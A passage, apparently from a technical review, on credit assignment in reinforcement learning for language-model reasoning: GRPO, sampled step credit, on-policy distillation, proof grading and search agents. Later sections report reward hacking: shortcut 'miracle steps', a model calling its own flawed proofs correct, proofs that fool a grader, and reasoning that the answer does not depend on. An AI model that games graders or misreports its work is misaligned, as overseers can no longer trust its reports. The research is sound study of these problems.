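In a separate study, sampled credit was no better than GRPO even after the same number of updates. The two methods finished within 3 points when the credit had a low weight, but sampled credit finished 12.4 points behind when the weight was high. The part of the update that only step credit could produce still pointed almost exactly in the direction that should have raised accuracy. However, the policy had moved much further from its starting point and become more random, which suggests that the signal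 was useful in moderation but weighted too heavily. A reward that passes a test on a single update can therefore still harm a whole training run.

### Cheaper estimates

The simplest way to reduce computation is to sample fewer continuations. Singh and colleagues estimated that randomness from sampling four continuations accounted for only about 4% of the size of a typical update, so using fewer should do little harm. They tested this on twelve new pairs of runs.

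| Continuations at each cut | Accuracy at the token budget | Gap to GRPO at equal tokens | Gap to GRPO at equal GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26.3% | −14.9 points | −7.8 points |
| 2 | 29.9% | −11.2 points | −5.1 points |
| 1 | 34.3% | −6.8 points | −2.2 points |

Even a single continuation at each cut used 70% of the tokens. VinePPO's accuracy rose with more continuations, but that comparison did not account for the extra compute they required.

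The limit on solution length also affected the result. In the runs above, a 380-token limit cut off 73% of the untrained model's attempts, so the policy partly learned to finish within the limit. With a limit of 768 tokens, the gap at equal tokens shrank from 14.3 to 6.6 points. The team then preregistered a comparison at this length and gave every method as much GPU time as GRPO needed to use up the token budget.

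| Method | Gap to GRPO |
|---|---|
| One continuation at each cut | −1.1 points |
| VinePPO-style credit, with four updates per batch | −1.1 points |
| Four continuations at each cut | −3.3 points |
| Four continuations, also used for training | −5.2 points |

The data are compatible with the one-continuation version being anywhere from 2.8 points behind GRPO to 0.5 points ahead. With 25% more time, this version reached the accuracy that GRPO had at the original time limit. The last method in the table also trains on the continuations, to make use of the compute that went into generating them, but this makes each update much slower.

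A critic needs no continuations. Singh and colleagues trained a linear critic on earlier rollouts to predict success from the policy's internal activations. When each segment's credit was the change in the prediction, accuracy at equal tokens was 0.4 points below GRPO's, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. When the prediction served only as a baseline for the final reward, accuracy was 0.7 points higher. Fitting the critic added almost a quarter to training time, and at equal GPU time the two versions trailed GRPO by 1.2 and 0.7 points, respectively.

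The team did not run this test on PRIME. Their poor result for a PRIME-style ratio, described earlier, came from a version without PRIME's trained scoring model. PRIME generates no extra text, so the main reason sampled credit failed doesn't apply to it, but it does need extra compute to run its scoring model.

### Choosing problems instead of crediting steps

The same protocol confirmed a gain from using computation to select problems instead. Groups whose results are all the same produce no update, so several methods select problems that the policy solves about half the time. Singh and colleagues drew 24 candidate problems for each update and used the policy's activations at the end of the prompt to predict its success on each. They trained on the six with predictions closest to one half and two others chosen at random.

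When both methods generated the same number of tokens, selecting problems this way raised the accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B by 1.7 points and that of Qwen2.5-1.5B by 0.8. With the same GPU time, the gains shrank to 1.0 points for the first model and 0.5 for the second. Both gains at equal tokens held in new runs and on 1,543 problems not previously used for evaluation. Picking eight of the 24 candidate problems at random did not help, so the gain came from which problems the method selected. Another popular method, which generates whole groups of answers and discards groups whose answers all have the same result, lost 1.8 points because the discarded text counted towards the budget.

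The other four models showed no significant gain on the standard set of problems. Selection always increased the share of groups with mixed results, but this did not predict where accuracy would rise. A better predictor was whether the policy was likely to fail most of the candidate problems, in which case choosing those with about a 50% chance of success moves training towards easier problems. This predictor held in five of six preregistered tests. The gain disappeared when the team aimed for problems with a 25% chance of success instead.

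Selection mostly helped early in training. On Qwen3-0.6B, it led by 1.9 points at the usual budget but by only 0.5 at twice that budget, a difference no longer clearly above zero. GRPO came within half a point of selection on both models when its initial learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was doubled, though on Qwen2.5-1.5B the rate then had to fall gradually to zero. Some reported speedups may therefore reflect a baseline that was learning too slowly.

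The verifier can also distort such comparisons, as with the drift away from boxed answers under the lenient verifier described earlier. In one study, accuracy under the lenient verifier and a strict one differed by more than 10 points in 49 of 408 evaluations. The drift occurred with and without the method under test, so it could favour either side. When the same team later used the strict verifier as the reward, none of 2,196 evaluations showed such a gap.

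These experiments are the most careful comparison of step credit and GRPO so far, but they cover a narrow range. The models have at most four billion parameters, every model in the tests of step credit comes from the Qwen family, and each run generates 8 to 35 million tokens. Step credit may help more in longer solutions, such as those of up to 65,536 tokens that DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote, because equal credit has more tokens to cover. The share of text used for continuations depends on the number of cuts, not on solution length, so five cuts would take up the same share in a long solution but would locate a mistake less precisely. Singh and colleagues also adapted published methods, including VinePPO, to their own training program instead of reproducing them exactly.

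### Where denser rewards helped

Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, report a small gain in mathematics from a judge model's scores. Ordinary judges name a single score, so different solutions often tie. Kwok and colleagues use the probabilities that the judge gives to every score on a 20-point scale and take the average:

score = Σ_g p(g) · g

If the judge gives 12 and 13 equal probability, the score is 12.5. The full method also averages over several criteria and repeated evaluations.

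Using these scores as a dense reward with GRPO on MATH made Qwen3-8B about 1.1 times as sample-efficient, so it needed about 9% fewer samples to reach the same result. This saves compute overall only if judging a rollout takes less than about a tenth of the compute needed to generate and train on it. In simulated robotics, training was about 1.8 times as sample-efficient, so the judge could use relatively more compute and still produce a net saving.

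Step rewards should help most when success is so rare that outcome reward has little to reinforce. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by varying how likely a model was to produce the desired result before training. One task was to write a particular film quotation. Qwen3-1.7B did so about 0.5% of the time, and training with a reward for the exact quotation raised this only to 10%. A graded reward, based on how many characters separated the output from the quotation, raised it to nearly 50%. The graded reward still scored the output as a whole, but it gave near misses more credit than complete failures.

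The other task was one AIME problem, which is to count the pairs of integers from −100 to 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), so the solutions lie on two lines. One line contains 67 of the pairs and the other 51, and both include (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117. A judge model gave partial credit for five components of a correct solution, with larger rewards for later ones.

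Clay and colleagues started from three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: the original, one trained on the correct solution, and one trained to avoid it. The table gives the share of 128 attempts that reached 117.

| Training | Trained on the solution first | Original model | Trained to avoid the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 26.6% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Outcome reward | 85.9% | 10.2% | 0% |
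| Step rewards | 86.7% | 92.2% | 0% |

With step rewards, the original model went from near-total failure to reliable success. Its solutions also combined steps differently from the solution the team had written. This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than make a model more consistent at what it already does often.

However, the conditions were ideal, because the team designed the judge around the solution to a single problem and trained and tested the model on that problem. A designer with a worked solution can also train the model on it directly. Doing that first and then rewarding only the answer reached 85.9%, almost as high. Step rewards would have a clearer advantage if the judge could recognize progress on problems without being given a solution.

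In the last column, the model that had trained to avoid the solution never reached the answer, even with step rewards, though its average reward rose to about 0.6, so it learned some of the intermediate steps. A model that had already practised the quotation did worse with the graded reward than with the all-or-nothing reward, probably because a close approximation earned almost as much as an exact match.

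### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation provides feedback on every token without sampling continuations or training a PRM. The policy, here called the student, writes its own solution. A second model, the teacher, reads it and gives the probability that it would have chosen each token in the same position. Each token then earns

reward = log π_teacher − log π_student

where the two probabilities are those that the teacher and the student give to the token. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is log 0.1, or −2.3. If the student gave 0.6 and the teacher gives 0.9, the reward is +0.4. On average the reward is negative unless the two models agree completely, so training moves the student towards the teacher's probabilities.

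Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares three training methods to ways of learning chess. Reinforcement learning is like playing games without a coach and finding out only who won. Imitating a teacher's solutions is like watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner gets into. On-policy distillation is like having a strong player grade each move the beginner makes.

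The argument that per-token scores from a teacher model speed up learning is that they carry more information than a verdict of right or wrong. A verdict carries at most one bit, however long the solution is, while the number of teacher scores grows with the solution's length. Many of these scores are close to zero because the two models assign similar probabilities, and they measure the teacher's preferences rather than correctness, but they can still locate a mistake. In one example from Thinking Machines Lab, a student model answers a question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan with simple arithmetic that ignores melting. The teacher gives low scores to the tokens that begin the misleading lines of thought, but doesn't penalize the wrong final answer, which is predictable from the earlier tokens. GRPO would have penalized every token equally.

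The scores also take little compute. The smaller student model generates all the text, and the teacher only scores it, which a GPU can do for all the tokens at once. Training can use unfinished solutions because the reward doesn't depend on the answer. Each token gets credit only for its own score. Thinking Machines Lab found no benefit in adding the scores of later tokens.

### Measured savings

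The clearest comparison with reinforcement learning is in *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), which covers Alibaba's Qwen3 family of models. The report takes an eight-billion-parameter model that had already imitated a teacher's solutions and trains it further in two ways.

| Further training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 42.8% | 42.0% | – |
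| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 55.5% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 65.5% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the GPU time. According to the report, it also increased the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts, from 90.0% to 93.3% on AIME 2024 and from 83.3% to 86.7% on AIME 2025, while reinforcement learning left both shares unchanged. Each increase is one extra problem out of 30, which is weak evidence that distillation taught the model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

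Thinking Machines Lab repeated the distillation with a similar model. After training on solutions to 400,000 prompts, the model scored 60% on AIME 2024, and about 150 updates of on-policy distillation raised this to 70%. The lab estimates that distillation took 9 to 30 times less compute than further training on the teacher's solutions would have, but it extrapolated the compute for that further training instead of running it. It did not base this estimate on a comparison with reinforcement learning. The lower figure applies if the teacher's solutions already exist, and the higher one includes the compute needed to generate them.

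In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a variant of on-policy distillation raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 10.0% to over 41% on AIME 2024 within 150 updates, while GRPO had reached about 25% by then and 35% after 240 updates. These counts exclude the 105 updates of GRPO training on the task that the eight-billion-parameter teacher had already received. On a set of logic puzzles, ordinary on-policy distillation improved at first, collapsed midway and ended below its teacher, so a signal on every token doesn't guarantee stable training.

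### Adoption in 2026

Developers now use the method mainly in the recipe described earlier, which combines several specialists into one model by sending each prompt to the teacher for its field. Lambert traces the recipe to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash model and reports that the latest GPT models use it too. *P²-MOPD* (2026), a paper on speeding up the recipe, reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi also uses it.

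The recipes differ in how much of the teacher's knowledge they use and whether they keep the outcome reward. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives each token the credit

A = log(π_teacher / π_student) + α · A_outcome

where A_outcome is an advantage based on the result and α is its weight. The student can therefore learn from its results where the teacher's advice is poor. It matched or exceeded the best teacher in most fields.

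*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, not just the one the student chose. This takes more memory but makes updates less noisy. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a student with twelve teachers of 250 billion parameters each. Only one teacher scores each solution, so adding teachers doesn't increase scoring computation. The developers keep all twelve in ordinary memory and load them onto the GPUs one at a time.

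### Why it needs a teacher

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in this kind of training, explains that distillation works on tasks that are too hard for outcome reward because the student needs a competent teacher rather than successes of its own. This moves the problem of rare successes to the teacher. The specialist teachers at Xiaomi and DeepSeek learned through reinforcement learning, so the compute needed to find good solutions is used earlier and can be spread over every student that learns from them. Ordinary comparisons of GPU time don't include this earlier compute.

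The teacher also has to give useful probabilities for text that it would not have written. *Muted Distillation* (2026) finds that a teacher reading a student's unfinished reasoning tends to hesitate and extend it instead of reaching a conclusion. The student learns to do the same, and its reasoning grows longer. According to the guide, both models must also divide text into the same tokens, and the student must already be able to produce attempts in a usable format.

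Thinking Machines Lab calls the reward "unhackable" because a student can score well only by producing tokens to which the teacher assigns high probability. This prevents the empty steps and one-line answers that PRMs rewarded, unless the teacher would write them too, but the teacher can still be wrong. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward-Aligned Distillation* that the standard method trains on every token whether or not the teacher's preference makes a correct result more likely. Their version uses outcomes to estimate how much following the teacher on each token would raise the student's reward after the next update, then strengthens, weakens or reverses that token's contribution accordingly. It outperformed ordinary on-policy distillation in mathematics and programming.

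A model can also be its own teacher. One copy is given only the problem and generates a solution. Another copy is given the correct answer or a worked solution, then scores the tokens the first copy generated. This removes the need for a stronger model, but the answer must already be known.

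## Whether rewarding answers alone produces sound reasoning

Most of the comparisons of learning speed above count correct final answers, so they can't show whether the policy also learned valid steps.

### DeepMind's comparison on grade-school problems

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, measured errors in both answers and reasoning. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 7,118 GSM8K problems and tested it on 1,319 others. Final-answer error was the share of problems with a wrong answer. Reasoning error was the share of correctly answered problems whose solutions contained at least one wrong step. To measure reasoning error, people judged 200 solutions with correct answers per model.

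For process supervision, the team trained the model to imitate the human-written solutions that come with GSM8K. For outcome supervision, they started with only five worked examples in the model's prompt. The model generated 96 solutions to each training problem, and the team trained it on those that reached the right answer. They repeated this for five rounds and kept the best version. In the test, each model generated 96 solutions to each problem and gave its most common answer.

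| Training | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Imitating human solutions, then answer-only reward | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Answer-only reward, starting from five examples | 23.5% | 19.8% |

Answer-only reward nearly matched imitation on final answers while using one to four tokens of human labelling per problem instead of hundreds. But its reasoning error rate was much higher, at 19.8%. The size of that gap is uncertain because the annotators often disagreed. The rate would be 7.9% if two annotators had to agree on an error and 31.7% if one was enough.

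Some of the errors were also mild. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model correctly calculated that he uses 6 masks a day and 12 in two days, but its reasoning included the nonsensical statement that he "goes out 6 face masks every day".

The middle row isolates the effect of the reward better than the other two. When the model had already learned from human solutions, adding an answer-only reward barely changed its reasoning error. The high error in the last row therefore probably comes more from the lack of human solutions than from the reward.

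### Why an outcome model learned to judge steps

Uesato and colleagues also trained two reward models. For the process reward model, people marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, and the model learned to predict whether the steps so far were correct. The outcome reward model learned to predict after every step whether the solution would end in the right answer.

The outcome model's predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcomes it was trained to predict only 77% of the time. The team's explanation is that recognizing a bad step is easier than checking an answer directly, which would require the model to solve the problem internally. In grade-school mathematics, a bad step usually leads to a wrong answer, so judging the steps is a good way to predict the result. Some mismatch with outcomes is unavoidable midway through a solution, since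 later steps may still go wrong, but the team found a similar pattern at the last step.

Training on the outcome model's scores therefore worked much like training on step labels. A policy that started from five examples had a reasoning error of 12.4% when trained on answer checks and 5.5% when trained on the outcome model's scores. In both cases, the outcome model also picked the final solution. For policies that began by imitating human solutions, the error was 3.4% with the outcome model's scores and 3.8% with the process reward model's, a difference well within the noise.

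The team warned that this might not hold outside mathematics, because in other fields bad behavior can improve the result. For instance, an assistant could raise its users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them.

### When answer-only reward favours valid steps

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, make the strongest case for answer-only reward. Suppose a share p of the policy's solutions use sound reasoning. Sound solutions reach the right answer with probability α, and unsound ones with probability β. For large groups, GRPO's average credit is then

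sound solutions: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ
unsound solutions: −p(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is larger than β, training makes sound reasoning more likely, even though nobody checks it.

Suppose 20% of solutions are sound, and that sound solutions reach the right answer 90% of the time and unsound ones 30%. Sound solutions then get an average credit of +0.97 and unsound ones −0.24. But an unsound solution that reaches the right answer gets +1.18, the same as a sound one that does, and 57% of the right answers come from unsound reasoning. The theorem by Wen and colleagues also treats all unsound reasoning as one group. If one shortcut, such as recalling a memorized answer, works 95% of the time, its average credit is +1.07, and training favours it over sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training can reinforce this kind of unsound reasoning.

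Training can also discourage a valid step because the policy can't reliably complete the solution from there. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) warns that if the starting model is weak, correct steps may not lead to correct answers often enough for the model to learn them. If setting up the right equation leads to a correct answer 10% of the time and guessing does so 20% of the time, answer-only reward teaches the policy to guess. Credit by change in value has the same problem because it is based on the same chances of success.

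Wen and colleagues tested their theory on a 32-billion-parameter model trained with answer-only reward. A smaller model judged the reasoning in each solution several times. With enough attempts, the untrained model found as many right answers as the trained one. When solutions also needed sound reasoning to count, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, even with 1,024 attempts per problem. This may help explain why *DeepSeekMath* found earlier that reinforcement learning did not raise the chance of at least one correct answer, since some of the untrained model's successes may have come from flawed reasoning. The trained model's advantage was less clear on two easier tests, and it disappeared on one that included many physics problems.

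In the team's own training run, the share of correct answers that had sound reasoning rose throughout. After 180 rounds, the policy answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but many of those solutions still contained flawed reasoning. GRPO can't correct these flaws once every answer in a group is right.

Rewarding answers alone does not improve reasoning on every problem. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) identifies a set of problems where, from the start of training, the reasoning behind the model's correct answers was much worse than on other problems. Training on other problems did not improve that reasoning.

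### Rewarding the derivation as well

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares two rewards for training the same four-billion-parameter model. The first depends only on whether the answer is right. The second is a score from 0 to 10, given by a model that reads the whole solution and applies criteria written for that problem.

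With answer-only reward, the policy sometimes jumped to a correct result without deriving it, which the team calls a miracle step. In one problem, it had to find every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. After two wrong guesses, it wrote down the right pair, checked it for n = 1, and eventually declared it the only solution.

The team suspected that the policy was recalling answers, so they made it answer without any reasoning. The right answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. This difference is consistent with recall but doesn't prove it.

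Rewarding the whole solution reduced miracle steps from 175 to 50. Cases in which the policy ignored a necessary condition, for example by dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero, fell from 232 to 113. Harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, which the team attributes to more detailed solutions.

The policy also found at least one correct answer with acceptable reasoning on 62.6% of the 2024 AIME problems, up from 26.7%. This result is less certain than the fall in miracle steps, because the policy had 1,024 attempts at each problem, and one mistaken approval was enough to count it as solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the scoring criteria and judged the results, though human checks found no bias towards the new policy. Mang and colleagues also acknowledge that the improvement may come partly from Gemini's ability rather than from the criteria.

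### Guess-and-check on science benchmarks

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for similar shortcuts in leading models' solutions to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. They counted a solution as "hacked" if it replaced an essential step with guessing, searching or recall and did not otherwise establish the answer. They accepted trying candidates if that was a recognized method and the solution covered every case.

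In one chemistry problem, a model had to identify a thallium salt that was 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate and confirmed that it fit, but did not calculate the metal percentages for thallium carbonate or thallium nitrate. A sound solution would have used the data to rule out both.

The team used 300 solutions labelled by experts with PhDs to develop and test a panel of three judge models. The panel decided each case by majority vote, and no model judged its own work. The panel agreed with the experts 75% of the time. It missed 39% of the solutions that experts considered hacked and wrongly flagged 17% of the clean ones.

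| Problems | Share of solutions flagged |
|---|---|
| Textbook and other easy problems | 2.2% |
| Competition problems | 28.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions | 37.4% |

These shares include solutions with wrong answers. Among correct answers to the harder problems, the share ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1, the weakest of the eleven models. Ren and colleagues treat all their figures as lower bounds because the panel misses many hacked solutions. But at the error rates above, false alarms outnumber misses when fewer than about 30% of solutions are hacked, so some of the lower figures may be too high.

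Some of the flagged solutions are arguably sound. In the paper's main example, a model must find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. Instead of using the intended method, it takes the sixth root of the number, tests nearby numbers and finds six primes with the right product. This check proves the answer because every number has only one prime factorization.

Ordinary step checking does not reliably separate hacked solutions from clean ones. Among solutions with correct answers, a step checker found no error in 14.7% of the hacked ones and flagged 53% of the clean ones for small slips. A search can be a poor substitute for a derivation even if every step is correct.

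The study measures how often finished models take shortcuts but doesn't establish why. In an appendix, Ren and colleagues suggest that answer-only reward is responsible, because guessing and checking then always brings more reward than giving up. They present this as a conjecture and say that testing it would take a controlled training experiment. Shortcut rates mostly fell between successive versions of a model, for example from 49.5% to 37.0% across three GPT models, although Claude Opus 4.8 had a higher rate than its predecessor. Developers may have changed their training methods in many ways between versions, so this trend neither supports nor refutes the conjecture.

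### Reasoning that the answer does not depend on

A model may also write out reasoning that it doesn't use. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning short at different points and measured how much this changed the probability of its final answer. If the probability hardly changed, the model had in effect settled on its answer before it began to reason. They also tested whether another model could work out the answer from the reasoning without seeing the question.

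In one study, researchers trained a three-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only its answers. During training, the model's answers came to depend less on its reasoning for 19 kinds of puzzle, and for 17 kinds the reasoning became less sufficient for another model to reach the answer. For the puzzles that ended up low on both measures, training the model to answer immediately gave similar accuracy. Rewarding only answers does not push a model to keep its reasoning useful on tasks it can do without reasoning.

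Both measures improved when the team first trained the model on a few dozen worked explanations from a stronger model. They also improved when the team added either measure to the reward, which did not reduce accuracy.

### Grading whole proofs

A proof has no short answer to compare with a key, so the reward has to come from judging the argument. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to grade proofs. Experts scored proofs 1 if they were complete and rigorous, 0.5 if they had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if they had a fatal flaw. The grader wrote an analysis of each proof and then gave its own score, s′. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s is the expert's score.

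This allowed a grader to give a bad proof the right score while inventing flaws. The team therefore had experts rate the grader's analyses and trained a second model to do the same. This model checked whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score, and the team multiplied the grader's reward by the second model's rating. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96 with no loss of accuracy in the scores, though the second model itself measured that quality.

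The team then used the grader to train a model that writes proofs. When asked to assess its own proofs, this model tended to call them correct even when the grader easily found mistakes. So the team required a self-assessment after each proof and based 24% of the reward on it. The table shows the highest reward that a correctly formatted response could earn.

| Grader's score for the proof | Model's score for its own proof | Highest reward |
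|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a flaw earns more than hiding it, but fixing it earns the most.

DeepSeek had avoided learned reward models when it trained R1 to reason. Here it used one as a grader, but kept retraining it on new proofs. To label a proof, the team ran the grader many times and had the second model check any reported flaws. The proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or 1 if no reported flaw was confirmed. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

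With extensive search, the finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human score was 90. Human experts marked these proofs, so the results don't depend on the grader's scores.

The model still receives only one reward per response, with none for individual steps. It learns to reason rigorously because the grader evaluates the whole argument. This approach depends on a capable grader. *QED-Nano* (2026), which trains a small model to write proofs in a similar way, reports that the Qwen3 models tested as graders could not reliably apply all of its marking criteria.

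### Proofs that a program can check

Lean, a programming language for mathematics, checks proofs without relying on a grader's judgment. The user states a theorem as a goal and gives a series of commands, called tactics, that reduce it to simpler goals until none remain. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* explains that Lean checks each tactic against the rules of logic and the theorems in its library. A small program called the kernel then checks that the result is a valid proof of the theorem.

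In the fraction problem, Lean would accept the step from x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 to 5x = 6x − 14 but reject the slip, 5x = 6x − 7, because it doesn't follow. A proof containing the slip would fail even if it ended with x = 14. If the verifier accepts a proof only when every step is valid, rewarding the final result also rewards sound reasoning.

De Moura (2026), Lean's creator, adds in *Lean* that users can export a proof and check it independently. De Moura gives the example of the mathematicians Alexeev and Mixon, who solved a problem with a $1,000 prize and used ChatGPT to write the Lean proof. Readers don't have to trust ChatGPT, because Lean checked the result. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes this kind of checking as a way around a bottleneck in mathematics, where no researcher can personally check every result.

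Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to find Lean proofs through reinforcement learning. According to Nature Asia, its training data contained 80 million statements automatically translated into formal language. Google DeepMind (2024) reported that AlphaProof and a geometry system together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Lean guarantees that the proofs it accepts are sound, so step rewards are useful only for helping a model learn to find them. In a failed proof, the tactics before the first error may be valid, and *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* rewards them differently from the error and everything after it, applying the rewards only at the first token of each tactic. In most tests, this worked better than rewarding only complete proofs. One seven-billion-parameter model went from solving 56.7% of a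 set of competition problems to 59.2%, with 64 attempts per problem.

Lean guarantees only that the formal proof is valid. A valid tactic may contribute nothing to the result, and Lean does not check any notes the model writes before the proof. It also cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Most of the reasoning that people want from language models has no formal version.

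### Reasoning that only reads well

When reasoning cannot be checked formally, its reward depends on a grader's judgment. A policy can then learn to write arguments that the grader accepts even though they are wrong.

Flawed reasoning can come to satisfy a grader even without training. In *Escaping the Cognitive Well*, a 2026 paper on competition mathematics, a model repeatedly revised its proofs in response to a grader's comments. Some of the final proofs were still flawed but looked largely or completely correct to the grader, which the paper compares to reward hacking. The grader's scores were also a poor guide to progress, since a promising new idea could reveal new difficulties and lower the score.

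Yu and colleagues anticipated that a model could exploit their added reward in a similar way, by repeating the question in its reasoning to make that reasoning sufficient for another reader. When they removed restatements of the question and measured again, the improvement remained, so the model had not merely learned to repeat the question. They still warn that detailed reasoning can make people trust a wrong answer.

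Rewarding or penalizing a model's visible reasoning during training can make that reasoning a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. Answer-only reward puts no direct pressure on the reasoning, which is an advantage when people want to read it to understand the model's behavior as well as to check its answer.

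## Agents that act over many turns

Most experiments described so far train a model to write a single solution. An agent instead takes a series of actions, such as searching a document collection, clicking on a shopping site or asking a patient about a symptom, and reads each response before it acts again. Each action and its response form a natural step, and many useless steps are easy to recognize from the response. For example, ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks, returns the message "Nothing happens." when an action has no effect.

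The final result, however, reveals less about each step. An ALFWorld attempt can last 50 actions, and Tao and colleagues describe attempts with tens or hundreds of tool calls. If an agent finds the right document and then misreads it, GRPO penalizes the search as much as the misreading. Many groups also contain no successful attempts. In the first round of training by Fan and colleagues, all eight attempts failed on 9 of 16 ALFWorld tasks and on 14 of 16 tasks in WebShop, the simulated shopping site.

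Monte-Carlo credit also becomes harder to use, because training has to restore the environment to the middle of an attempt before it can sample continuations. A simulator can do this slowly, but nobody can rewind a live website after a purchase. If the environment responds unpredictably, a change in value also partly reflects luck. For example, an ordinary query would get more credit if the search engine happened to return a good page.

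Agents often return to the same situation. GiGPO, which Fan and colleagues use for comparison, uses this to compare the results of actions that different attempts took from the same state. Suppose two attempts reach the same kitchen. If one opens the fridge and succeeds while the other walks away and fails, opening the fridge gets credit. GiGPO learns to attribute credit without a critic or extra continuations, but it gives no credit where no state recurs or where every attempt fails.

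### Rewarding a search for the evidence it finds

When a question has a known answer, a designer can reward a search for making that answer easier to predict. Tao and colleagues score how predictable the answer is after each tool call, given the agent's whole transcript. Because the transcript includes the agent's own reasoning, the agent could raise its score by writing down likely answers without finding any evidence.

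Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, remove this opportunity. Their method, ECA, shows a frozen copy of the current policy only the question and the documents found so far. Let Φ be the average log-probability that this copy gives to the tokens of the reference answer. With at most three searches per attempt, the return for search k is

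return = (Φ after the last search − Φ before search k) / 6

A search therefore also gets credit for later progress, which matters if it finds a name the agent needs for its next query. Training compares each return with those for the same search position in other attempts at the question. It splits the eight attempts into two halves, subtracts the other half's mean from each return, and divides by the other half's standard deviation or 0.25, whichever is larger. It limits the result to between −2 and 2, multiplies it by 0.1, and adds it to the GRPO advantage of the search and the reasoning just before it. A search that returns no new document can't receive positive credit from this term.

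### One question under two designs

One of the paper's test questions asks where the country with the code ISO 3166-2:CV is located. The reference answer is "central Atlantic Ocean". An agent trained with GRPO found that the code belongs to Cabo Verde, repeated the same query twice and answered "Cabo Verde". An agent trained with ECA identified the country, then searched for its location and found the answer.

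Suppose one of eight training attempts follows the country's name like this, the other seven repeat the first query, and Φ takes these values.

| Attempt | Before searching | After search 1 | After search 2 | After search 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the name | −4.0 | −3.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Repeats the query | −4.0 | −3.8 | −3.8 | −3.8 |

The attempt that follows the name has returns of 0.53, 0.50 and 0, and each of the others has returns of 0.03, 0 and 0. The better attempt is compared with a half containing four attempts that repeat the query, so its first two searches each get the maximum of +0.2. Those four are compared with the half that contains the better attempt, so their first two searches each get −0.05. The remaining three attempts get 0.

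All eight attempts start with the same search, and its credits of +0.2 once and −0.05 four times sum to zero. At the second search, training favours following the name over repeating the query. These credits would be the same even if all eight final answers were wrong.

*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* (2026) takes the standard from the group's results instead. Its agent, FactAgent, stores short facts from the documents it reads. Training groups facts with the same meaning across attempts. If N attempts contain a fact and S of them succeed, the fact's utility is

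utility = (S + 0.5) / (N + 1) − success rate of the group

The added halves keep a single lucky success from counting too much. The potential of an attempt is the hyperbolic tangent of the summed utilities of its distinct facts, which keeps it between −1 and 1. The reward for storing a fact is the resulting change in potential, and a fifth of that reward goes to the search that found the fact.

Suppose only the attempt that follows the name succeeds, so the group's success rate is 0.125. The fact that the code belongs to Cabo Verde appears in all eight attempts and gets a utility of 1.5/9 − 0.125 = 0.04. The country's location appears only in the successful attempt and gets 1.5/2 − 0.125 = 0.63. The potential rises from 0 to 0.04 and then to 0.58, so finding and storing the location earns 0.54, of which 0.11 goes to the second search.

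If all eight attempts fail, the utilities are 0.06 for the country's name and 0.25 for its location. The location still gets a higher utility, but only because fewer attempts found it. An irrelevant fact, such as the country's population, would get the same 0.25 if one attempt stored it. ECA can distinguish these facts because it uses the reference answer, while FactAgent needs some successful attempts to identify which facts helped.

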